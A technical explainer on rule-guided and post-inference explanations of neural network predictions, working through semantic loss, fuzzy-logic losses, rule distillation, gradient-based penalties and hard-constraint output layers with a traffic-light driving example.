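# Rule-guided and post-inference explanations of neural network predictions

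## Two meanings of "explaining" a neural prediction

A neural network is a mathematical function, fitted to examples, that turns an input such as a camera image into numbers such as the probability that the image shows a red traffic light. People who rely on a network often want to know why it gave a particular answer, and researchers offer two different kinds of method. Rule-guided methods use explicit rules to shape or restrict what the network outputs. Post-inference methods, also called post-hoc methods, leave the answer unchanged and produce an account of it afterwards ("inference" here means running a trained network). Researchers describe both as explanation, and sometimes as reasoning. However, someone can know that an answer obeys a rule without knowing how the network arrived at it, and a convincing account of how it did so can be false.

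### Networks, weights and rules

The network receives an image as a list of pixel values. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a nonlinear function to each sum, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The results become the next layer's inputs, and a final step maps the last layer's outputs to the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the outputs on labelled examples are close to the labels.

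*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) represents a trained driving model as a function m(A, x), which gives every label A a number between 0 and 1 for every input x. The model predicts A if m(A, x) is above a threshold chosen by the user, and "not A" otherwise.

Anyone who has the weights can repeat this arithmetic exactly, but will learn little from doing so. In *Symbols and Neurons*, a review of symbolic explanation methods, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026) give three reasons. First, what the network has learned is spread over many weights, up to trillions in the largest models, so usually no single weight represents "red light". Second, the layers compose nonlinear functions, so the effect of a small change in one place depends on the values everywhere else. Third, a large network can rely on correlations that predict well but mean nothing to the people concerned. For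 example, a driving network might have learned to rely on the brake lights of the car in front, which tend to come on when the traffic light is red, and a list of weights would not show whether it had.

A rule is a much simpler object, a logical statement that a given output, or a given pair of input and output, either satisfies or violates. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) uses the test from ordinary logic, which substitutes the predicted values for the variables and checks whether the formula is true. For example, a prediction violates the rule that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once if it contains both labels, and satisfies the rule otherwise. Checking this doesn't require looking inside the network, and the result would be the same if the labels had come from a lookup table or a coin toss.

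Giunchiglia and colleagues wrote 243 rules for real driving videos, which show how much such statements can exclude. The 41 labels allow about 2.2 trillion combinations, and the rules admit just under five million of them. They kept only rules that every human-made label in the dataset satisfied, and left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because real pedestrians sometimes cross elsewhere. Six leading video models of the time, trained without the rules, broke at least one of them in more than 90% of their predictions. One of the more accurate models broke the rules more often than a less accurate one. The models are old now, but their results show why rule-guided methods are useful, since training on examples that all satisfy a rule does not by itself teach a network to follow it.

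### How the IJCAI survey draws the line

Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025) contrast the two families in the introduction to *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, a survey presented at the IJCAI conference. The survey covers methods that combine neural networks with symbolic components such as logical rules and solvers, and it complains that authors often apply the label "neuro-symbolic" to methods that claim reasoning or interpretability without any such structure. It also identifies "a key notational misunderstanding" between rule-guided and post-inference strategies, which both aim to supply a rationale for a prediction. Rule-guided methods constrain the output to meet specific criteria, whereas post-inference methods work backwards from the result to reconstruct a plausible, readable path that could have led to it. The survey adds that nobody should take words like "reasoning" as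 evidence of human-like faculties.

Neither definition requires an explanation to show what actually happened between the input and the answer, which is what most people would expect of one. Constraining an output limits which results are allowed, but many different computations can produce the same allowed result. Reconstructing a plausible path identifies one that could have led to the result, but not necessarily the one that did. Particular methods may do more than their definition requires, since a rule can itself be a step in calculating the answer, and a reconstruction can be accurate. Whether a method does so has to be established from how it is built or from evidence, not from the family it belongs to.

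Delvecchio and colleagues sort the methods in their survey by what happens to the symbols, rather than by this distinction. Their categories are methods that extract rules from data, enforce existing rules, or generate programs. Other authors use "knowledge injection" and "knowledge extraction" for roughly the same two families. "Notational" may also be too mild a word for the problem, because an engineer can use every term correctly and prove that a car's outputs never break a traffic rule, yet not know what made the car stop.

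### Three questions inside "why?"

Someone who asks why the car stopped may want to know any of these things:

- Is this output permitted?
- What computation produced it?
- Would a person accept the reason?

Whether a rule permits an output is the easiest question to settle, because it takes only the rule and the output. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) describes such a check for pharmaceutical quality control. A language model reads the report of a manufacturing fault and grades it minor, major or critical. Software then checks that the grade is one of those three words, and that a critical grade triggers the mandatory notice to the regulator. Rombach and colleagues point out that a language model can produce a well-formed grade that is factually wrong, and that a check on form will not catch it. The check is also limited by the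 rule itself, since few rules cover everything that matters.

Which computation produced an output is a fact about the network, regardless of what anyone thinks of the answer. Researchers can study that computation at different depths. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of attempts to reverse-engineer networks, distinguishes between which algorithm a network implements and whether a compact set of rules can summarise its behaviour. A summary can closely match the network's outputs and still describe a procedure that the network does not run.

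Whether someone accepts an explanation depends partly on who they are. A passenger may be content with "the light was red", but an accident investigator would want to know which part of the image mattered and how much.

An explanation can be accurate even when the prediction it explains is wrong. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes this point for models used in science. It argues that a correct report of what a model relies on describes the model, but that using the model's outputs as evidence about the world is justified by checking them against the world. Developers often need accurate explanations of bad predictions.

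### Faithfulness and plausibility

The questions about computation and acceptance correspond to two technical terms, faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the prediction. Plausibility is how convincing it is to people, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers kept conflating the two and should evaluate them separately.

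Credit decisions offer a simple example of faithfulness. Lenders in the United States must state their principal reasons for turning down an applicant. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) interpret this requirement as a legal demand for faithful explanations. If a model refused a loan because of the applicant's debts, a notice is faithful if it names the debts and unfaithful if it names a short credit history instead, even if a short history would have been a respectable reason to refuse.

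Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate plausibility with a text generator that writes a justification for each decision of another model. Its developers train it on explanations that people wrote, so it learns to produce what a person would say in such a case. The result may read very well, but nothing in that training ties the text to the calculation it is supposed to explain. Jacovi and Goldberg also describe how such an explanation can mislead a judge, who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a persuasive explanation, and takes it for the actual basis for the prediction. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst outcome in that setting, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

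The definition of faithfulness is not settled. Jacovi and Goldberg refer to the model's "true reasoning process", while Shanklin and colleagues refer to its behaviour for a particular input. A researcher can test behaviour by changing the input and watching the output. A reasoning process is harder to identify, because it is not obvious what counts as one in a long chain of multiplications. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general requirement leaves choices open, and they prove that three existing measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Anyone who calls an explanation faithful therefore needs to name the test they used.

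The gap between the two properties matters in practice for driving. Some recent models take in camera images and produce both a planned path and a rationale in English. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) observes that many of these models predict the path through a separate output component or as extra tokens added to the vocabulary, and that neither design guarantees that the stated rationale controls the motion. Such a car could stop at a red light because the car in front had braked, but report that it stopped for the light. The stop would be permitted and the reason would sound plausible, but the explanation would be false.

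### A driving network with one rule

Suppose a driving network takes one image and outputs three probabilities: 0.6 that there is a red light (R), 0.3 that there is a pedestrian in the road (P), and 0.5 for the action "stop" (S). The rule is "if R or P, then S", written (R ∨ P) ⇒ S. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) uses this same rule for an autonomous car. The rule is one-way, so it permits a car to stop on an empty road with no red light. The two-way version in Marconato and colleagues would forbid that, because the car must stop if and only if there is a red light or a pedestrian.

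If we treat the three outputs as independent, the probability of any combination is the product of the probabilities of its parts. For example, the combination of a red light, no pedestrian and no stop has probability 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21. The eight possible combinations have the following probabilities.

| Red light | Pedestrian | Probability with "stop" | Probability without "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
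| yes | yes | 0.09 | 0.09 (violates the rule) |
| yes | no | 0.21 | 0.21 (violates the rule) |
| no | yes | 0.06 | 0.06 (violates the rule) |
| no | no | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Three of the eight combinations violate the rule, and together they have probability 0.36. The other five satisfy it and have probability 0.64. If the user thresholds the probabilities at 0.5, only the red light is above the threshold, so the prediction is "red light, no pedestrian, no stop", which breaks the rule.

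Independence is a simplification. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, stress that it is a modelling choice and that other designs let the variables depend on one another directly. On a real road, red lights and stopping are correlated, and a model that represented this correlation would distribute probability differently across the table. Independence here also describes only how the three reported numbers combine. The network computes all three from the same image through the same layers, and we cannot tell from the numbers alone whether the evidence for a red light contributed to the 0.5 for "stop".

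### Where the rule enters

Methods for dealing with this network differ in the point at which the rule, or some other readable account, comes in. Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz (2022), in *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints*, separate methods that put rules into the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, from methods that constrain the outputs. Adding the designs that reason with the rule, and those that explain afterwards, gives four places:

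- In the training loss, the developer adds a penalty that grows with the probability of breaking the rule, here 0.36, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it.
- In the output layer, a final step changes the network's outputs so that "red light" or "pedestrian" can never appear without "stop".
- In the computation itself, the network supplies only the probabilities of a red light and a pedestrian, and a logical procedure works out "stop" from them.
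- In an account written afterwards, the network gives its answer as before, and a separate procedure then produces a rule, a set of decisive inputs or a piece of text to account for it.

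## Penalising rule violations during training

The loss in ordinary training, or task loss, measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. The simplest way to bring in a rule is to add a second term:

total loss = task loss + λ × rule loss

The rule loss grows as the outputs move further from satisfying the rule, and the developer chooses its weight, λ (lambda). When λ is zero, the rule has no effect. A larger λ reduces violations but also reduces agreement with the labels. The rule is a soft constraint because the network can still break it, though doing so adds to the loss.

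Training relies on the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. An output either satisfies a rule or doesn't, and slightly changing one weight usually doesn't affect the result. A loss that only counted violations would therefore have a gradient of zero almost everywhere. To avoid this, developers replace the yes-or-no result with a number between 0 and 1, using either probability or fuzzy logic.

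### The semantic loss

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, used probability. They treat each output as the chance that a biased coin lands on "true", toss all the coins independently, and work out how likely the result is to satisfy the rule. The semantic loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. For a rule α and predicted probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is, up to a constant factor:

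L(α, p) = −log Σ [ Π pᵢ × Π (1 − pⱼ) ]

The sum runs over every combination of true and false that satisfies α. Within each combination, i runs over the variables that are true and j over those that are false.

In the driving example, with 0.6 for a red light (R), 0.3 for a pedestrian (P) and 0.5 for "stop" (S), the permitted combinations had a total probability of 0.64. The network breaks the rule only if it reports a red light or a pedestrian but does not stop, so the total can also be calculated as 1 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.7). The semantic loss is −ln 0.64, or about 0.45. It would be zero if the outputs were certain to satisfy the rule, and it grows without limit as the probability of satisfying it approaches zero.

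Xu and colleagues listed properties that such a loss should have and proved that only this formula has them all, up to a constant factor. For example, making a rule stricter must never lower the loss, and a rule that only states one label must give the usual training loss for that label. The independent coin tosses are built into these properties, so the proof does not remove the simplification that Marra and colleagues warned about.

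Adding up the permitted combinations one by one is impractical for large rule sets. The 243 rules of Giunchiglia and colleagues permit nearly five million combinations, and training would have to add them up for every image at every step. Xu and colleagues instead compile the rule once into a circuit of additions and multiplications, which gives the loss and its gradient in time proportional to the circuit's size. For some rules, exact compilation is also a hard problem.

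The semantic loss doesn't need labels, so Xu and colleagues also applied it to unlabelled examples. With only 100 labelled images of handwritten digits, a plain network reached 78.5% accuracy. Adding the semantic loss for "exactly one digit is the answer" on the unlabelled images raised this to 98.4%, because it trained the network to favour one digit strongly for each image. When every image was labelled, the loss made almost no difference (99.34% without it, 99.36% with it), because each label names exactly one digit and a network that fits the labels already satisfies the rule.

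### Complying by not reporting the red light

The gradient shows how training on the rule loss would change the driving network's outputs. At the current values, the loss falls at a rate of about 1.13 per unit increase in S, 0.55 per unit decrease in R, and 0.31 per unit decrease in P. A training step would therefore raise "stop", as the rule's author intended, but it would also lower "red light" and "pedestrian".

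If training leaves R and P unchanged and raises S to 0.95, the loss falls from 0.45 to 0.04. If it instead leaves S at 0.5 and lowers R and P to 0.05 each, the loss falls to 0.05. The rule loss is about the same for a car that brakes for red lights as for one that no longer reports them, because "if R or P, then S" is true whenever R and P are both false.

Labels can prevent this. If the image is labelled "red light", the usual task loss pushes R up at a rate of 1/0.6, or about 1.67, while the rule penalty pushes it down at a rate of 0.55 × λ. R therefore rises unless λ is above about 3. An unlabelled image has no task loss to counteract the penalty.

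Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, set up this failure with handwritten digits. They removed the labels of all the sixes from the training data and supplied a rule instead: if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. When tested on sixes, the network trained with the semantic loss never answered "9" for the rotated images, so it never broke the rule, but it recognised none of the sixes. A plain network trained without the rule also missed every 6, but it classified about two thirds of the rotated sixes as nines, which is what the rule needs in order to apply. Training with the rule had removed the one observation from which the network could have learned what a 6 is. It also lowered overall accuracy from 88.4% to 76.1%.

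Two of the seven rule-based methods in the comparison avoided this failure and recognised more than 90% of the sixes. One of them was Takemura and Inoue's own. But the semantic loss never violated the rule, so anyone who looked only at violations would have picked it as the best.

### Fuzzy logic and the choice of operators

Fuzzy logic gives statements a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and redefines "and", "or" and "not" as arithmetic on those degrees. In the version named after the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, "not A" is 1 − A, "A or B" is A + B, capped at 1, and "A and B" is A + B − 1, or 0 if that is negative. "If A, then B" means "not A, or B".

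On the same driving numbers, "R or P" has truth value 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. The whole rule has truth value (1 − 0.9) + 0.5 = 0.6, and a developer could use the shortfall of 0.4 as the rule loss. The truth value is close to the probability of 0.64, but this loss trains the network differently. Because the truth value here is 1 − R − P + S, the loss pushes all three outputs equally hard, whereas the semantic loss pushes S about twice as hard as R. The loss also falls to zero once S reaches 0.9, although independent coin tosses would still break the rule about 7% of the time. It is also zero for a network that gives 0.5 to both "red light" and "stop" and 0 to "pedestrian", even though the chance of a violation is 25%.

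Other fuzzy logics give different numbers. Product logic multiplies degrees of truth for "and", while Gödel logic takes the smaller value for "and" and the larger for "or". The result can also depend on the rule's wording. "If R or P, then S" means the same as "if R then S, and if P then S", but the two versions can have different truth values.

| Method | "If R or P, then S" | "If R then S, and if P then S" |
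|---|---|---|
| Probability (semantic loss) | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Product logic | 0.64 | 0.595 |
| Łukasiewicz logic | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Gödel logic | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Xu and colleagues regard this dependence on wording as the main fault of fuzzy losses. They tried two reasonable fuzzy versions of "exactly one digit is the answer", and both gave nearly constant values, so the network could learn nothing from them.

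The choice of fuzzy operators also affects accuracy. Takemura and Inoue trained networks to read digits from pairs of images labelled only with their sum, changing only the fuzzy operators. The networks read 91.7% of digits correctly with product logic, 87.5% with Łukasiewicz logic and 82.9% with Gödel logic. They attribute the Gödel result to that logic's gradient, which affects only the value that currently determines the minimum. In the driving example, Gödel logic would likewise adjust only S. This avoids suppressing the red light here, but if R were 0.4 instead of 0.6, Gödel logic would adjust only R.

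A rule's effect on training also depends on which operators the developer chooses. Two teams could start from the same traffic rule, choose different operators, and train networks that respond differently to the same image.

### "A but B" and the weights

Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016), in *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, trained networks to classify sentences from reviews as positive or negative. Their best-known rule covers sentences of the form "A but B", such as "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb", and requires the sentiment of the whole sentence to match that of clause B. The method takes the sentiment of clause B from the same network's prediction on that clause alone, not from a human label, so if the network misclassifies the clause, the rule uses the wrong sentiment.

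The method has two steps, projection and distillation. Projection corrects a prediction. It looks for new probabilities that stay close to the network's own but agree better with the rule, and the solution is a simple formula:

q(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(−C × (1 − r(y)))

Here p(y) is the network's probability for label y, r(y) is the fuzzy truth value of the rule if y is the answer, and C is the rule's strength, which Hu and colleagues set to 6. Suppose the network gives the example sentence a 0.4 chance of being positive and gives "the acting is superb" a 0.9 chance. With their operators, the rule has truth value (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95 for "positive" and (2 − 0.9)/2 = 0.55 for "negative". The formula multiplies the 0.4 for "positive" by 0.74 and the 0.6 for "negative" by 0.07. After rescaling, the chance of "positive" is 0.88. This changes the prediction at test time without changing the network's weights.

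Distillation is meant to build the rule into the network's weights. At each training step, the program projects the network's predictions, correcting them to fit the rule, and trains the network on a mixture of the true labels and the projected predictions. The projected predictions act as a "teacher" and count for more as training goes on. The rule loss is the distance between the network's prediction and the projected one. After training, the developer can use the network without the rule or project its predictions one last time.

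On a standard set of film reviews, Hu and colleagues reported 87.2% accuracy for the plain network, 88.8% after distillation and 89.3% after adding a final projection. This suggested that the trained weights already captured most of the rule's benefit.

Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*, reran the published code with 100 random seeds, which set arbitrary starting points for training. Using many seeds mattered because the plain network's accuracy, when trained on whole sentences only, ranged from 83.5% to 87.2% depending on the seed. That gap was wider than any improvement Hu and colleagues had reported. Their averages for the "A but B" sentences were as follows.

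| Version of the network | Average accuracy on "A but B" sentences |
|---|---|
| Plain network | 80.25% |
| With distillation | 82.17% |
| With projection | 89.56% |
| With both | 89.13% |

The test set has about 210 such sentences, so distillation corrected about four of them and projection about twenty. Almost all of the benefit came from applying the rule to the finished prediction rather than from training the network on it. Describing the distilled network as following the rule would therefore be mostly wrong.

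Krishna and colleagues also tried a network with no rule but with better word representations, taken from ELMo, a language model that represents each word according to its context. This network scored 86.51% on the same kind of sentence. It learned from whole sentences only, while the networks in the table also learned from labelled phrases, so it should be compared with a plain network trained the same way, which scored 78.69%. Adding projection to the ELMo network raised its score by only 0.7 points, which was not a statistically significant gain.

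They conclude that ELMo learns the "but" rule implicitly, and point out that after training, its representations of words in the same clause resemble one another. This shows that the network separates clauses A and B, but not that clause B decides the answer, since a network that was better at judging whole sentences would get many of the same sentences right. A later audit of "A but B" classifiers examined this directly.

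Gupta, Robles-Kelly and Bouadjenek (2020), in *Feature Extraction Functions for Neural Logic Rule Learning*, say that combining rules with a network provides a "rule-based ante-hoc explanation", meaning one that is in place before the prediction. The results of Krishna and colleagues make this description hard to accept for distillation, but it is more reasonable for the method that Gupta and colleagues propose, which deletes clause A and gives the network only clause B. If the program also deletes clause A at prediction time, that clause cannot have influenced the answer.

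Their results also raise a doubt about the rule itself, which matters because a penalty pushes a network towards a rule whether or not it is true of the data. On film reviews, deleting clause A raised accuracy on "but" sentences from 79.0% to 88.7%. On customer reviews of products, it lowered accuracy from 73.1% to 69.2%, and distillation lowered it slightly, to 72.4%. The margins of error are several points wide, so the drop may be due to chance, but the rule clearly didn't help there.

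### Penalties on the explanation

A penalty on outputs cannot choose between two computations that give the same outputs. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed putting the penalty on an explanation of the network instead. They used the input gradient, which is a simple attribution: for each part of the input, it measures how much the output would change if that part changed slightly. A person marks the parts of each training example that should not matter, and training penalises large gradients there. The loss is:

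L = cross-entropy + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d ( Aₙd × ∂/∂xₙd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term, for "right answers", is the cross-entropy task loss. In the middle term, for "right reasons", xₙd is feature d of example n, and Aₙd is 1 if someone has marked that feature as irrelevant and 0 if not. ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability of class k, so the bracket measures how sensitive the log probabilities are to a feature marked as irrelevant. The last term keeps the weights θ small, as in ordinary training.

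One experiment used small coloured images that a network could classify correctly in two ways, by checking either whether the four corner pixels had the same colour or whether three pixels in the top row all had different colours. Without the penalty, the network relied on the corners every time, but it switched to the top row when the corners were marked as irrelevant. Because both methods gave the right answer for every image, no rule about outputs could have caused or detected that switch.

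In another experiment, Ross and colleagues added a misleading clue to pictures of handwritten digits. Each training image had a grey square in one corner, and its shade revealed the digit. In the test images the shade was random. A plain network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on ordinary digits. A developer could try the same with the driving network by marking the brake lights of the car in front, but someone would have to mark them separately in every image because their position changes.

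Developers normally choose weights such as λ₁ by checking accuracy on held-out data. That is awkward here because the held-out data contained the same misleading squares, so a network that relied on them would have scored higher. Ross and colleagues suggest raising λ₁ until the "right answers" and "right reasons" terms are of similar size.

Ross and colleagues call input gradients "necessarily faithful to the model". This is correct in a narrow sense, since the gradient is an exact calculation of how the network responds to a very small change in one particular input. But a network can depend heavily on a feature without responding to small changes in it. Suppose it gives one answer for squares darker than a certain grey and another for lighter ones. The gradient would be close to zero for a very dark square, even though the answer depends on the square. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that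 gradients can vanish far from the boundary between two answers, and that other methods are better at showing which features matter.

A small gradient is even weaker evidence after this kind of training, because the penalty directly reduces the gradient. The random grey squares are a better test. They changed the clue by large amounts and accuracy held up, which is good evidence that the network no longer relied on it. Even so, the mask only specifies which features the network should ignore, not how it should use the others.

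### How often trained networks still break the rule

Many outputs still broke the rules in early experiments. Xu and colleagues trained a network to find shortest paths on a small grid, with the rule that its output must form a real path between the two given points. The semantic loss raised the share of outputs that followed this rule from 7% to 70%.

More recent measurements show that this depends heavily on the task. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 18 tasks with and without the semantic loss, and counted how many predictions satisfied the correct rule. One task was adapted from the driving videos of Giunchiglia and colleagues.

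| Task | Predictions satisfying the rule, no penalty | With semantic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what a car may do | 90% | 92% |
| Labelling driving videos | 65% | 81% |
| Finding a path on a game map | 86% | 91% |
| Sudoku | 11% | 23% |
| Ranking types of sushi by preference | 6% | 88% |

Across all 18 tasks the average gain was about nine percentage points, but more than half of that came from the sushi task, and the median gain was only three. After training with the penalty, about one prediction in five on the driving videos still broke a rule. That rate may be acceptable if the rule is meant to help learning, but not if it is a safety requirement.

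Satisfying the rule improved the predictions only slightly. On the sushi task, the networks learned to produce valid rankings, but most of these were still wrong. Their F1 score, which measures how well predicted labels match the true ones on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.16 to 0.18.

Bortolotti and colleagues also used rules that language models had written from descriptions of the tasks, and some of these were mistaken. Rules that permitted too much did little harm. But when a rule excluded answers in the training data, the task loss pushed the network towards those answers while the rule loss pushed it away, and the network could end up satisfying neither. In the worst case, the share of predictions that obeyed the correct rule fell from 91% to about 2%.

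A penalty suits rules that have exceptions. *Neuro-Symbolic Hierarchical Intention Anticipation in Human Behavior* (2026) describes a network that predicts a person's next actions and their overall goal, such as a morning routine. Training penalises pairs of consecutive actions that never occur in the training examples, but doesn't forbid them, because some of them appear in correct test sequences. The correct answers never include actions that cannot belong to the predicted goal, so the program blocks such actions at prediction time instead of relying on a penalty.

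The two losses inevitably conflict to some degree when the training examples break the rule. *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic* (2025) trained a network to imitate demonstrated movements while obeying constraints that the demonstrations did not meet. The imitation loss and the constraint loss could not both reach zero, and slight violations could remain. The constraint loss also stayed above zero for movements that satisfied the constraint, because the method smooths the loss to make training work.

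Semantic loss is therefore a poor substitute for counting violations. With a threshold of 0.5, a driving network that outputs 0.51 for "red light", 0 for "pedestrian" and 0.49 for "stop" breaks the rule with a loss of 0.30. A network that outputs 0.4 for all three predicts none of them, so it satisfies the rule, but its loss is higher, at 0.48.

### After training

The rule is only part of the training loss, so nothing enforces it once training is over unless the developer adds an output layer that does. Without that layer, if the car reaches an unfamiliar junction, the network can predict a red light without also predicting "stop".

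A low rule loss also doesn't show that the network uses the rule. The penalty can make the outputs for "red light" and "stop" correlate, but it doesn't add a step that computes one from the other. Both outputs could still depend on the brake lights of the car in front.

Some networks satisfy rules they were never given. Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026), in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, generated artificial tasks in which every training label satisfied a known logical rule. On one group of tasks, a plain network broke the rule in 10.5% of its predictions. A second network, which predicted the outputs one at a time and took the earlier ones into account, broke it in only 1.1%, and it made no violations on the most restrictive tasks. This network had no penalty or access to the rule, but learning which outputs tend to occur together was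 enough for it to comply. The study did not test rule losses, but a network like this could score very well on one. To find out whether a car's network brakes because of the red light, an engineer would therefore have to intervene, for example by covering the light in the image and checking whether the probability of "stop" falls.

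## Guaranteeing that outputs satisfy the rules

A training penalty only makes violations rarer. To prevent them entirely, a developer can make the rule a hard constraint by adding a final step that converts every network output into one that obeys the rule. The driving system then cannot output "red light" without also outputting "stop", whatever image the camera delivers.

The guarantee covers only how the outputs relate to one another. If the network fails to detect the red light and predicts neither a red light nor a stop, its output satisfies the rule and remains unchanged.

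### Removing the forbidden outputs

The most direct method sets the probability of every combination that violates the rules to zero, then renormalises by dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1. In the driving example, it divides the probability of each of the five permitted combinations by their total, 0.64.

| Permitted combination | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
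| Red light, pedestrian, stop | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Red light, no pedestrian, stop | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| No red light, pedestrian, stop | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Neither, stop | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Neither, no stop | 0.14 | 0.22 |

Adding up the rows gives the new probability of each label. "Stop" rises from 0.50 to 0.78, "red light" falls from 0.60 to 0.47, and "pedestrian" falls from 0.30 to 0.23. These changes come entirely from the rule, so any other image given the same three initial probabilities by the network would get the same correction, even if its "red light" was a reflection in a shop window.

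"Red light" becomes less likely even though the rule doesn't forbid red lights. If a red light requires stopping, then not stopping implies that there is no red light. The network gave "no stop" a probability of 0.5, which counts as evidence against a red light in the calculation.

The system still has to turn the probabilities into a prediction, and to guarantee that the prediction satisfies the rules, it has to choose between whole combinations. The most probable permitted combination is "red light, no pedestrian, stop". Applying a threshold of 0.5 to each label separately gives "stop" with neither a red light nor a pedestrian, which also satisfies the rule but describes a car that stops for no reported reason. Separate thresholds can break other rules. If a traffic light must have exactly one colour and each of the three has probability 1/3, none reaches 0.5 and the system reports a light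 with no colour.

Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, built this procedure into a layer that replaces the last layer of a network:

p(y | x) = q(y | x) × c(x, y) / Z(x)

Here q(y | x) is the network's probability for combination y given input x, and c(x, y) is 1 if the combination satisfies the rule and 0 if not. Z(x) is the total probability of the permitted combinations, which is 0.64 in the example and also appears inside the semantic loss. The layer can mix several distributions, so it can represent dependence between labels, such as the tendency of red lights and stopping to occur together.

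In one test, a network had to find the path with the lowest total weight across a 12 × 12 map from the game *Warcraft II*. Without the rule, 56.9% of its outputs were connected paths, and the semantic loss raised this only to 61.2%. With the layer, every output was a connected path, and the share that matched the correct path exactly rose from 55.0% to 78.2%. The share of individual squares labelled correctly fell slightly, from 97.7% to 96.3%. This can happen because a valid but incorrect path may differ from the correct one in many squares, while an invalid path may have only one wrong square.

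The layer's main drawback is the computation it requires. Like the semantic loss, it relies on compiling the rule into a circuit, and larger circuits make each prediction slower.

### Adjusting one output at a time

Other designs avoid adding up combinations. *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2021) starts with hierarchies of labels. In medical images, for example, "stomach" implies "gastrointestinal system". The paper's layer leaves the specific label's score unchanged and sets the general label's score to the maximum of its own score and the scores of the labels that imply it. In the driving example, "stop" becomes max(0.5, 0.6, 0.3) = 0.6, and "red light" stays at 0.6. Since "stop" can never score lower than "red light", the rule holds at any threshold.

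Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz extended the layer to rules with several conditions, such as "if the image shows the abdomen, but neither the middle nor the upper abdomen, then it shows the lower abdomen". The layer's running time grows in proportion to the number of rules. However, the layer only adds labels, so it cannot enforce "not both red and green", which requires removing one. Of the 243 driving rules that Giunchiglia and colleagues wrote, 214 exclude a pair of labels in this way. Later layers can handle such rules. *PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) describes a software package that reads a list of rules from a file and builds the corresponding layer, which developers can use during training or add to a trained network.

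Training a network with such a layer attached can cause an error that mirrors the suppressed red light of the previous section. Suppose a car has to stop for a reason other than a red light. The network gives "red light" 0.3 and "stop" 0.1, and the labels are "no red light" and "stop". The layer copies 0.3 into "stop". With the usual loss, the derivative with respect to the red light score is 1/0.7 − 1/0.3, or about −1.9, so training would raise that score. The network would learn to report a red light that isn't there, because doing so raises the final score for "stop". Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz changed the loss so that the red light score counts toward "stop" only when there is a red light. In this example, training then lowers "red light" and raises "stop" directly.

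*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) introduces a layer designed for larger problems. The layer goes through the variables in an order the user chooses and gives each one the highest-scoring value that is compatible with the rules and the earlier choices. Before training, a program works out which early choices would leave a later variable with no permitted value, so that the layer always avoids them. This preparation can take exponentially long when many variables constrain one another.

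The order in which the layer handles the labels can change the outcome. Suppose it treats the tie at 0.5 as "no stop". If it handles the red light and the pedestrian first, it keeps "red light", which rules out "no stop", so it switches to "stop". If it handles "stop" first, it keeps "no stop" and then has to delete "red light". The following table compares the designs on the same raw output.

| Method | Red light | Pedestrian | Stop | Prediction |
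|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw network output | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Red light, no stop (violates the rule) |
| Remove and renormalise | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.78 | Red light, stop |
| Take the larger score | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | Red light, stop |
| One at a time, "stop" last | 0.60 | 0.30 | just above 0.50 | Red light, stop |
| One at a time, "stop" first | just below 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | No red light, no stop |

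All four corrected predictions satisfy the rule, but in the last row the car drives on. The corrected scores also differ a lot, so they shouldn't be read as the network's own estimates. For example, the score in the fourth row is "just above 0.50" only because the layer makes the smallest change that reverses the decision.

### Shields for actions

In reinforcement learning, a program known as an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A shield is a component that stops the agent from taking unsafe actions. It can remove them from the list of options before the agent chooses, or check the chosen action and replace it if necessary. (The layers in *PiShield* share the name but correct predictions, not actions.)

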